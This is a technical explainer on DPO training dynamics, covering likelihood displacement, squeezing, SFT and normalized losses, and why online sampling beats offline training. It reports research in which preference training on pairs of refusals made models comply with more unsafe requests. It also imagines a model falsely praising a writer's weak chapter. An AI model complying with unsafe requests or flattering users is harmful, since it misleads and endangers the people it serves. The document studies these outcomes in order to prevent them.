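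The drop from 99% to 3% is harmless, since a user would hardly notice a lowercase "yes" in place of "Yes". The smaller drop in the last row is harmful because some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The same thing happened without the SFT stage, and with IPO in place of DPO.

A model summarizes the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and has a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens are similar, most of their shared meaning cancels in the subtraction, and the resulting vector may point toward an unrelated meaning.

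In a toy example, each token's vector is a single number: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden embedding in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, which is also the direction of "Yes". Suppose the model starts at 90% "No", 8% "Never" and 2% "Yes", and training moves the hidden embedding by 2 while the tokens' numbers stay fixed. The model ends at 45% "No", 0.5% "Never" and 55% "Yes". With β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

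For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H_c and H_r be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

CHES = ⟨H_c, H_r⟩ − ‖H_c‖²

and a higher score predicts more displacement. They tested this by running DPO on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more its chosen responses lost probability, while the chosen responses in low-scoring groups gained. The number of edits separating the two responses, an earlier candidate for the cause, had no such predictive power. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one.

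The safety experiment shows that displacement can make a model that already refuses most unsafe requests refuse fewer of them. Razin and colleagues had instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B each write two responses to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. A judge model labeled refusals as better, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs should have taught the models to refuse more, but on the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on test prompts dropped by similar amounts.

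For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. These pairs were longer versions of "No over Never", and training moved probability from refusals to compliance. The models had written these responses themselves, so starting with on-policy data didn't prevent the problem. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs with no refusals.

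Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Those pairs tended to have one refusal and one compliant answer. Developers who build preference data for safety may therefore do better to discard pairs with similar responses than to collect more of them.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) start from the softmax arithmetic above. Training against one label moves probability mostly to the other label that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the model's predictions are sharply peaked and the rejected label is already improbable. Responses from another model or a person are usually improbable because they contain many tokens that the trained model would rarely pick.

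DPO's weights do little to prevent this. They depend on how far a response's probability has moved from the reference model's, so a rejected response that the reference model would write once in a million tries still starts with the same weight, β/2, as a likely one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly traces squeezing in vision-language models to such "easy negatives".

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses that weren't in the training data, such as rephrasings of the chosen and rejected responses. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely. The probability of rephrasings of the chosen response fell more slowly than that of rephrasings of the rejected one, so the models had learned the preference.

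To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland looked up the model's most probable next token at every position in each chosen response. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. By comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90. Each top token is predicted from the preceding words of the chosen response, not from the previous top token, so together they don't form a text that the model would write. The increase measures how much more peaked the predictions became, which may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

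They propose running SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that DPO is no longer lowering the probability of responses that were already improbable. The table shows the resulting model's win rate against a model given ordinary SFT, after the same amount of DPO for both.

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Win rate, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
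| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training the model to imitate the worse responses made it slightly worse but made DPO work better afterward. The size of the improvement differs between the two judges.

Likelihood displacement is the fall in the chosen response's probability, and squeezing is one account of where lost probability goes. Squeezing doesn't explain every case of displacement, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats the two as one phenomenon. In the "No over Never" experiment on OLMo, "No" began with 85% of the probability. Pushing down "Never" should have squeezed even more probability into "No", but "No" fell to 1% because the two tokens are similar.

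### What the rejected half of the update contributes

Both accounts describe individual updates or total changes in probability, so they don't separate the effect of the rejected responses from that of the chosen ones. Wang and colleagues rewrote DPO as two SFT terms with opposite signs and measured each separately with a method they call endpoint probing.

The endpoints are the final model's responses to held-out prompts. At each checkpoint saved during training, each half of the DPO update gets a score, which is the inner product of two directions: the parameter change that half would make and the change that would make the endpoints more likely. A positive score means that the half was moving the model toward its eventual behavior. Because gradients add, the scores of the two halves sum to the score of the whole update. In a check against real training steps, the score predicted the change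 in the endpoints' likelihood almost perfectly.

These scores are the basis for the earlier finding that the chosen half contributes most to the model's movement toward the endpoints on familiar prompts, while the rejected half contributes more late in training on prompts from another dataset. On the unfamiliar prompts, the two halves moved the model in opposite directions, with the rejected half moving it away from the endpoints at first and the chosen half doing so later. A 1.7B Qwen3 model showed a similar shift.

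A half can be useful even when its score is negative. Wang and colleagues removed the rejected half early in training, when its score was negative, and in a separate run removed the chosen half late. Both changes lowered the model's win rate. Gradually shifting the weight from the chosen half to the rejected half worked better than standard DPO. Under this schedule, training began as weighted imitation and ended as training only against the rejected responses.

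The endpoints are the responses the model ended up giving, good or bad. If DPO had taught a model to comply with unsafe requests, the updates that caused the compliance would score positively. So the results show that rejected responses influence behavior on unfamiliar prompts, but not that the influence is always good.

### Adding an SFT term

The most common remedy for displacement is to add λ times the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss. In the three-answer table, this makes perfect imitation the best policy and rules out the counterexample. As intended, the added term also keeps the chosen responses' probability from falling much. With λ = 0.5, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the chosen reward stayed within about 0.07 of its starting value while the margin over the rejected responses grew by 7. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, an SFT term prevented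 the drop in refusals, though filtering the data raised refusals more.

Some losses seem to need the term to work at all. When *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) removed it from a loss that ranks several solutions to hard arithmetic problems, the share solved on the first attempt fell from 39.75% to 6.69%.

The best weight on the SFT term may be small. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 on an 8B Llama 3 model and got the best result at 0.03. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. They report that at λ = 0.5 the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, so at 0.03 it was only about 6% as large.

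Yuan and colleagues got a larger gain by changing DPO's weights. Suppose the reference model gives a rejected response 20 times the probability of the chosen one, and training has cut this ratio to 2.7. The model still ranks the pair incorrectly, but with β = 1 the sigmoid factor in DPO's weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.12, because the weight depends on how far the ratio has moved from the reference model's. When the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability, their method treats the two probabilities as equal, which puts the factor at 0.73 here. In the same comparison, the method raised the length-controlled win rate to 28.8% and the raw win rate to 28.5%.

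An SFT term also brings back the drawbacks of imitation. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in parentheses.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with SFT term | Normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
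| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 (−2.8) | 20.1 (+3.9) | 25.5 (−1.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 (−3.3) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 25.0 (+3.0) |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 (−1.6) | 2.7 (−4.9) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

With the SFT term, Llama's win rate fell far below its level before training, probably because many of UltraFeedback's chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes. Earlier experiments also found that SFT on weak chosen responses made models worse, and an SFT term strong enough to stop displacement may also be strong enough to do this damage. But Mistral's benchmark scores improved the most with the SFT term, so it doesn't harm every model.

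Yin and colleagues vary the balance between SFT and DPO during training. Their loss is α times the DPO loss plus 1 − α times the SFT loss, where α is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the response's tokens. Training starts close to SFT and moves toward DPO as these probabilities rise. They also point out that displacement can be useful. If the task is to write faster code and the dataset lacks the fastest solution, some of the probability that leaves the chosen response may go to a better one. They expect SFT to be enough for a task like writing correct code, where a checker can confirm that the chosen answer is right.

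### Normalized rewards

The method in the table's last column, normalized DPO, penalizes a change in the *combined* probability of the chosen and rejected responses:

λ · ( log [ (π(y_c) + π(y_r)) / (π_ref(y_c) + π_ref(y_r)) ] )²

(Im and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of each response's full probability, which is tiny for a long response.) With λ = 1, the penalty for the counterexample is 0.84, since the pair's combined probability fell from 0.5 to 0.2. Perfect imitation has a penalty of 0.48. The penalty is zero when the chosen answer gains exactly the probability the rejected one loses, so the unseen answer stays at 0.5.

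The penalty adds a positive weight to both responses when their combined probability has fallen and a negative weight to both when it has risen. An SFT term always pushes the chosen response up, whereas the penalty has no effect until probability moves between the pair and other responses.

Normalized DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models, although the gains in win rate were modest. The paper describes Llama's gain over DPO as more than 20%, but the scores in its table give 15%. Adding the same penalty to SimPO had mixed results.

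The paper's analysis of individual tokens also helps explain why models improve under DPO even as the chosen responses become less likely. In the Llama model, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically fell by about 10. A drop of 10 in one token is enough to make the whole response about 22,000 times less likely. A chosen response can therefore become much less likely mainly because a few of its words have.

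### Tapering the push

Le Roux and colleagues address the missing lower bound directly with tapered off-policy REINFORCE, which treats successes as SFT does and multiplies the negative weight on each failure by the importance weight π/μ, capped at 1. The negative weight therefore shrinks as the model becomes less likely to repeat the failure.

Weighting a rejected response's gradient by π/μ, the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that sampled it, keeps the loss bounded below. Since (π/μ)∇log π equals ∇π/μ, training lowers the response's probability instead of its log-probability, and a probability can't fall below zero. Dynamic fine-tuning weights demonstrations in the same way, which has the drawback of neglecting improbable tokens. This neglect is useful for rejected responses, because the model no longer needs training against failures it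 has already stopped producing.

In the earlier example with fixed data and weights of +0.5 and −0.5, the push on θ stayed at 0.25. With tapering, it falls to 0.007 by the time the scattering answer reaches 99% probability. Le Roux and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3 model on saved solutions to GSM8K's math problems. As the model moved away from the policy that generated them, plain REINFORCE with negative weights made it much worse, and PPO stopped improving it. DPO did better but fell well short of the tapered method.

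Tapering may discount long responses too quickly, because even a tiny fall in each token's probability brings the importance weight close to zero. After that, the method is close to SFT on the successes, and failures affect training only if the model is still likely to repeat them.

### Training on failures alone

Suppose a dataset for the sky question contains only ocean answers labeled as wrong. SFT with positive weights would make the ocean answer more likely, and zero weights would change nothing. Only a negative weight can move the model toward the scattering answer, so in this case, at least, preference training is more than weighted imitation.

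When there are only two possible answers, probability taken from one goes to the other. When there are more, it goes mainly to the remaining answers the model already gave the highest probability, so the method relies on those answers being good. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, negative preference optimization, which developers use to make models forget private or harmful text. On a test with made-up facts, its updates moved two small Llama models steadily toward their final responses, even though the training data contained no examples of what to say instead. Because these negative updates were the only updates, a positive score is less informative here than it was for DPO. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper on reasoning by Zhu and others, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement*, as evidence that suppressing bad outputs can shift a model toward better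 ones.

This is less surprising when the failures are fresh samples, because under the policy gradient, pushing down every failure has the same average effect as pushing up every success. The two methods can still differ on a limited sample. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts, there is a 99% chance that all eight fail. Filtered SFT then has nothing to train on, while negative-only training has eight failures. But each failure carries little information because it rules out only one of a great many wrong answers.

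When a dataset contains plenty of successes, the treatment of failures can matter little. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared three methods that dropped failed solutions, weighted them or included them like any others. The resulting changes to the model's parameters pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.97, and accuracy on GSM8K differed by less than a percentage point. An offline version of GRPO, which gives below-average solutions negative weights, produced changes in a much more distinct direction, with a cosine of 0.73 to SFT's. DPO's changes also differed from SFT's, but its learning rate was a tenth as large and it used about a fortieth as many examples, so the rejected responses may not be the reason.

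## Why does training on the model's own samples often work better?

RLHF samples new responses from the model throughout training, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Sampling usually works better in experiments. This is surprising because, in theory, both methods reach the same policy, and the samples add no new information about human preferences.

### Two routes to one policy

RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and then trains a policy on its scores. DPO maximizes the same likelihood with the implicit reward in place of the reward model. If the reward model can express exactly the same functions as the implicit reward, both methods minimize the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same reward function. RLHF then has to find the policy that maximizes this reward with a KL penalty. DPO has already found that policy, because the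 optimal policy's implicit reward equals the reward function up to a constant for each prompt.

If β = 1 and 73 of 100 verdicts on the sky question favor the scattering answer, the reward model assigns it a reward 1 higher than the other answer's. Reinforcement learning then adds 1 to its log-odds, which raises its probability from 40% to 64%. DPO fits the policy to the verdicts directly, which also raises the log-odds by 1 and the probability to 64%.

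Swamy and colleagues prove two versions of this result. The first leaves out the reference model and rewards the policy for spreading its probability across responses. This version holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover few of the possible responses. The second includes the reference model but assumes the policy class contains the best policy. Both versions assume perfect optimization.

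Sampling can't add information either. A reward model's score for a new response is derived from the comparisons in its training data. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any.

### Online DPO against offline DPO

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the gap remains in a fair comparison by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO with the same hyperparameters for both the offline and online versions. The offline version trained on human comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint and adding one linear layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries with the highest and lowest rewards became the new training pair.

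With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points of win rate after the same number of gradient steps. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the human data. Adding a round of online DPO after offline training also helped more than a second pass over the original comparisons. The online round improved the regularized likelihood objective too, so GPT-4o's judging can't fully explain the gains.

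This setup is only loosely online, because the policy writes its summaries once, before the round begins, and training then runs on that saved set. The comparison also changes the chosen responses, which are now the best of 25 attempts. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most in DPO data, so some of the gap may come from better examples.

### Explanations that don't quite work

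The obvious explanation is that feedback on a model's own responses is more useful than feedback on other text. Swamy and colleagues object that the feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so it adds no new information. In principle, one could even compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling anything. But this argument doesn't settle how much a model learns in a limited number of steps. Feedback that adds no information might still help the model learn, just as students benefit from exercises whose answers all follow from the textbook.

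The researchers nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, and the win rate barely changed. This suggests that the gap doesn't come from redundant data making a solution easier to find, as extra filled-in cells do in a Sudoku even when the original clues already determine the answer. If it did, more redundant data should have helped more.

Perhaps reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons covered summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. Online DPO still improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, but when both methods started from the SFT model, online DPO only matched offline DPO. They call this unsurprising, because the reward model was relabeling the kind of samples that GPT-4o had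 already labeled. Still, the result counts against the view that the source of the samples doesn't matter, because online DPO lost its advantage from the same starting point once the offline data came from the model itself.

Another possible explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar text. The researchers built three scorers from the same model and data: an ordinary reward model that gives one score to the whole response, a scorer that adds up the policy's token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts those of the reference model. On held-out human comparisons, the ordinary reward model did best and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The same order emerged as n grew when each scorer was used to pick the best of n new summaries. So a separate reward model is more accurate even on familiar text, though these results don't explain why.

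### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that checking a response is often simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that a route should reach the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy has to learn which direction is best at every point.

DPO can't avoid the harder task, because its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. To get each term right, the model has to know how promising a token is in light of everything that could follow. With β = 1 and no reference model, this value is

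Q(prefix, token) = log Σ_y exp(r(x, y))

where the sum runs over every response that begins with that prefix and token. A model that knows these values already knows the best policy, since applying a softmax to them gives its next-token probabilities. An ordinary reward model only has to learn r, and reinforcement learning does the rest.

RLHF and DPO can express the same functions, so the equivalence theorems still hold, but the two methods find different functions from limited data. Neural networks tend to need few examples to learn a simple function. If the true reward is simple, the reward model will probably approximate it well, and reinforcement learning then computes the optimal policy for the learned reward. RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct likelihood training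 would match RLHF if it could search the same restricted set and the reinforcement learning step were exact. They know of no practical way to restrict the search without training a reward model first. With unlimited data the gap should disappear, because the comparisons would then determine the policy completely.

In one of their tests, which was to pick the best of n summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. So judging summaries doesn't take much capacity. The test doesn't measure how much capacity writing them takes, so it supports only half of the claim. Noise in the human verdicts might also have limited all the reward models to about the same accuracy.

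The theory also predicts that the online advantage shrinks when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They asked for two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write, and online DPO raised the win rate by about one point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A perfect judge would need to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online DPO didn't improve the model in this test, but another pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the model hadn't reached its limit.

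Both predictions could have failed, so their success is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterward. But each result also has a simpler explanation. Two-word summaries can't vary much, so many of the samples would be identical and sampling would help little. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so it may score summaries poorly, and poor labels wouldn't help under any theory.

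### A good judge that can't write

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) challenges part of this explanation. If DPO's implicit reward were inaccurate because the model also had to learn to write good responses, then a model that can't write them should have an inaccurate implicit reward too.

A model's implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one even if the model almost never generates a correct response. To construct such a model, we can multiply the reference model's probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β) and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The implicit reward of every correct response is then exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect one. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the factor is about 148, so if the reference model finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model finds one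 at most about 148 times in a trillion.

The researchers then trained a 1B Pythia model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. DPO's implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. When asked to write routes, the DPO-trained model produced no correct ones, even for networks in its training data.

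This weakens the argument that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model has to learn a more complicated object. It doesn't refute the idea that a reward model narrows the search over policies, since Razin and colleagues didn't compare online with offline training. Online training couldn't have helped this model either, since even a perfect reward model can't reward correct samples if the model never produces any.

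Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the hidden embedding of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens. Two ways of saying the same thing compete for probability, so training can make one more likely and the other less likely.

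To test this, Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were right every time, while the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit rewards had the preference backward on almost all the paraphrases.

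The effect was milder with real data. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Implicit rewards did worse than ordinary ones on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, and on the ordinary test set. On math and code, they did about as well or better. This suggests a more modest reason for the online advantage. A DPO model's implicit reward may be too low for good answers in the model's own wording, and a separate reward model can score them more accurately.

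### Responses the dataset doesn't cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap to what happens outside the dataset. Its proof that DPO can fail uses three responses, one of which the reference model never gives. Suppose this third response is a nonsense answer to the sky question. With β = 1, the target policy gives the scattering answer 64% of the time, the ocean answer 36% of the time, and the nonsense answer never.

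Now suppose that both implicit rewards DPO learns are 0.1 too low. Both probabilities shrink by a factor of exp(−0.1), to 58% and 32%, and the remaining 10% goes to the nonsense answer. With β = 0.1, the same error would give that answer 63%. The error doesn't change the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards.

In this example, the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be large. If the reference model gave the nonsense answer one time in a billion, the divergence at β = 1 would be about 1.8, compared with 0.12 for the target policy.

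RLHF would penalize the nonsense, because it measures the KL penalty on the model's own samples. Song and colleagues prove that this limits how far RLHF's best policy can move from the reference model. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The best policy must do at least as well as the reference on average reward minus penalty. The reference has a penalty of zero, so the best policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in average reward, which is at most 2R. Since the penalty is β times the KL divergence, the divergence can't exceed 2R/β. DPO has no such limit, because nothing bounds its implicit reward on responses outside the data.

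To guarantee a good result, DPO needs *global coverage*, meaning that the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least 1/C, for some number C. RLHF needs only *local coverage*, meaning that no policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference model makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does. In both cases, the possible loss of reward grows in proportion to the coverage constant C, which can differ between the two.

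These are worst-case guarantees, so we can't infer much about a particular model from them. C has to be at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is astronomical for text. The limit for RLHF is also loose. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.05, it allows a KL divergence of 200, while the DPO models in the experiments below reached only 45 to 69. Song and colleagues also point out that a policy can have a modest KL divergence and still make some responses exponentially more likely.

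As a remedy, they propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which runs DPO on the saved pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples, which need no preference labels. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO's KL divergence | HyPO's KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
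| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO also outperformed DPO on an 8B Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback, with a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

So fresh samples can help without any judge, by showing how far the model has drifted. But HyPO still did worse than PPO on summaries, and Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage isn't the full explanation. (The two papers share three authors.) They add that SimPO does well without a reference model, and that the two sides of their own experiment had different results despite using the same regularizer.

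### When the reference model prefers the worse answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence on paper is itself conditional. According to them, it depends on a hidden assumption that the policy RLHF would find gives the chosen response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. With Δr for the difference in reward, this requires

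log(π_ref(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) > −Δr/β

The condition fails when the reference model favors the rejected response strongly enough to outweigh the reward. In the sky question with β = 10, for example, the reference model gives the ocean answer 60% of the time, and RLHF's best policy raises the probability of the scattering answer only to 42%. Yang and colleagues say that RLHF stops at this compromise while DPO keeps raising the probability of the chosen response, so the two methods optimize different objectives.

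The example doesn't support this. With the mixed verdicts that Bradley-Terry predicts, DPO's loss is also lowest at 42%. With a single verdict, DPO does move toward 100%, but it also does so at β = 1, where the condition holds and RLHF stops at 64%. So whether DPO and RLHF agree depends on the mix of verdicts in the data, not on the condition.

The proof has the same problem. To show that the methods differ, Yang and colleagues take a pair that violates the condition, hold its label fixed, and show that a policy that assigns the chosen response a higher probability has a lower DPO loss. That step would also work for a pair that satisfies the condition. They also grant in their appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid in either case.

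They report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by tens of units, with a standard deviation of 47, while the average reward term Δr/β is only 0.20. In effect, the condition therefore depends on whether the chosen response is the more probable text. Much of the spread in log-probabilities probably comes from length, because a longer text is almost always less probable than a shorter one. An average Δr/β of 0.20 at β = 0.1 also implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Bradley-Terry judges would split 50.5 to 49.5 at that difference, so the reward scores are probably on some other scale.

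In practice, DPO's training signal on a pair can weaken before the chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one, a problem Yuan and colleagues had also identified. This paper's fix, constrained preference optimization (CPO), requires a larger gap between the two responses. To test it, the researchers damaged the reference model by running SFT on the rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset, then trained on the rest. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 15.5% to 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, and CPO reached 24.3% to 27.6%. With an undamaged reference model and an earlier version of the judge, CPO's lead was only 1.5 points.

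These results support the larger margin, but they don't explain why online methods perform better. The comparison doesn't include an RLHF run, and the paper's formula implies that RLHF would also prefer the worse answer in the cases at issue.

### Fresh samples, a judge and negative weights

Unlike SFT on saved responses, online DPO trains on the model's own samples, uses a judge to score them, and puts negative weights on the worse ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* classified methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they lower the probability of some responses. The table uses the same scheme and adds a column for the judge.

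| Method | Model's own samples | Judge of those samples | Negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | No | None | No |
| DPO on saved pairs | No | None | Yes |
| HyPO | Only for the KL penalty | None | Yes |
| Filtering with a reward model | Yes | Learned | No |
| Filtering with an answer checker | Yes | Exact | No |
| Online DPO, PPO | Yes | Learned | Yes |
| GRPO on math problems | Yes | Exact | Yes |

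That 2024 paper found that methods using fresh samples or negative weights generally beat offline likelihood training, and that the two benefits complement each other. Both matter most when the reference model rarely gives the best responses. If it gives them often, offline SFT can be enough.

HyPO's gain over DPO shows that the model's own samples can help even when no judge labels them. In the experiment by Swamy and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o's labels with a reward model's made little difference on the narrow dataset, where the SFT model had written all the summaries. A reward model is useful mainly because it can easily label new samples once the model has changed.

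That leaves the negative weights. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated filtering with reinforcement learning on math problems. In each round, the current model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems, and a program rather than a learned judge checked the final answers. The filtering method, RAFT, then ran SFT on the correct solutions. An improved version, RAFT++, adds the clipped importance weights that PPO uses when it takes several steps on the same samples. The table gives average accuracy on three math benchmarks.

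| Method | Wrong solutions | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | Rejected responses | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | Dropped | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | Negative weights | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | Negative weights | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | Dropped | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | Negative weights | 56.3 | 28.4 |

With fresh samples and an exact checker, filtering comes within 0.2 points of GRPO on one model and 0.8 on the other. One reason to expect this is that filtering's rewards of 1 and 0 differ from REINFORCE's +1 and −1 only by a constant baseline and a factor of two, so the two methods' average policy-gradient steps on fresh samples point in the same direction.

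Iterative DPO also used fresh samples and negative weights, yet it scored lowest. Nearly all of its deficit against plain RAFT comes from Minerva Math, where it scored 31.2 and RAFT scored 40.8. The two methods were within 1.5 points of each other on the other two benchmarks. The iterative DPO runs also used a different codebase, so the results don't cleanly isolate the effect of training on comparisons instead of filtered samples.

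Fresh samples don't always beat saved ones. In Gan and colleagues' comparison, GRPO did worse than SFT on DeepSeekMath. SFT trained on good solutions from outside the model, whereas GRPO trained only on what the model could write itself.

Negative weights can do harm when every attempt at a problem fails. The table shows the weights for a problem with four attempts. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation.

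| Correct attempts | RAFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No training | −1 on each | No training |
| One | +1 on the correct one | +1 on the correct one, −1 on the others | +1.73 on the correct one, −0.58 on the others |
| All four | +1 on each | +1 on each | No training |

If all four attempts at a problem are wrong, REINFORCE lowers the probability of each and has no good solution to make more likely. Equal weights on fresh samples have no effect on average, but four samples give a noisy estimate, and further steps on the same samples push the model away from them. When Xiong and colleagues removed problems with four wrong attempts from each round, REINFORCE improved markedly on the Llama model. Removing problems with four correct attempts had little effect. Removing both kinds brought REINFORCE to 56.4 on the Qwen model and 28.5 on the Llama model, about the same as GRPO.

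They conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mostly because it skips problems where every attempt fails. But subtracting each problem's average reward also gives those attempts zero weight, and REINFORCE with only that change didn't improve. Dividing by the standard deviation added little once they had filtered out those problems. The explanation is therefore incomplete, though training on problems where every attempt fails does seem to cause harm.

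The failures matter more as training goes on. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed down after about 100 rounds and then fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, also dropped much faster than GRPO's. A model that keeps writing the same solutions gives the checker little new to reward. Xiong and colleagues then raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% for the Llama model, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Entropy stayed higher, and RAFT++ improved late in training without any negative weights. So the failures help at least partly by preserving variety, and developers can preserve some of it in other ways.

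## Do preferences teach values that filtered examples do not?

Filtering works well on math problems, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Values are harder to filter for because most answers to a delicate question are better than some alternatives and worse than others. A filtered dataset keeps the answers that passed but not their ranking.

### Two sets of values, one filtered dataset

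Suppose a writer shows a model the weak first chapter of a novel and asks for an opinion. The model can give tactful criticism, blunt criticism or false praise. Two developers both rank tactful criticism first. One cares most about honesty and ranks blunt criticism second, while the other cares most about kindness and ranks false praise second. If each developer keeps only the best answer, their datasets are identical, and SFT gives them the same model.

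DPO can give the developers different models. Suppose the choices of each developer's judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward of 3 for the best answer, 2 for the second best and 0 for the worst, and β = 1.

| | Tactful criticism | Blunt criticism | False praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Filtered SFT, either developer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DPO, honesty first | 83% | 15% | 2% |
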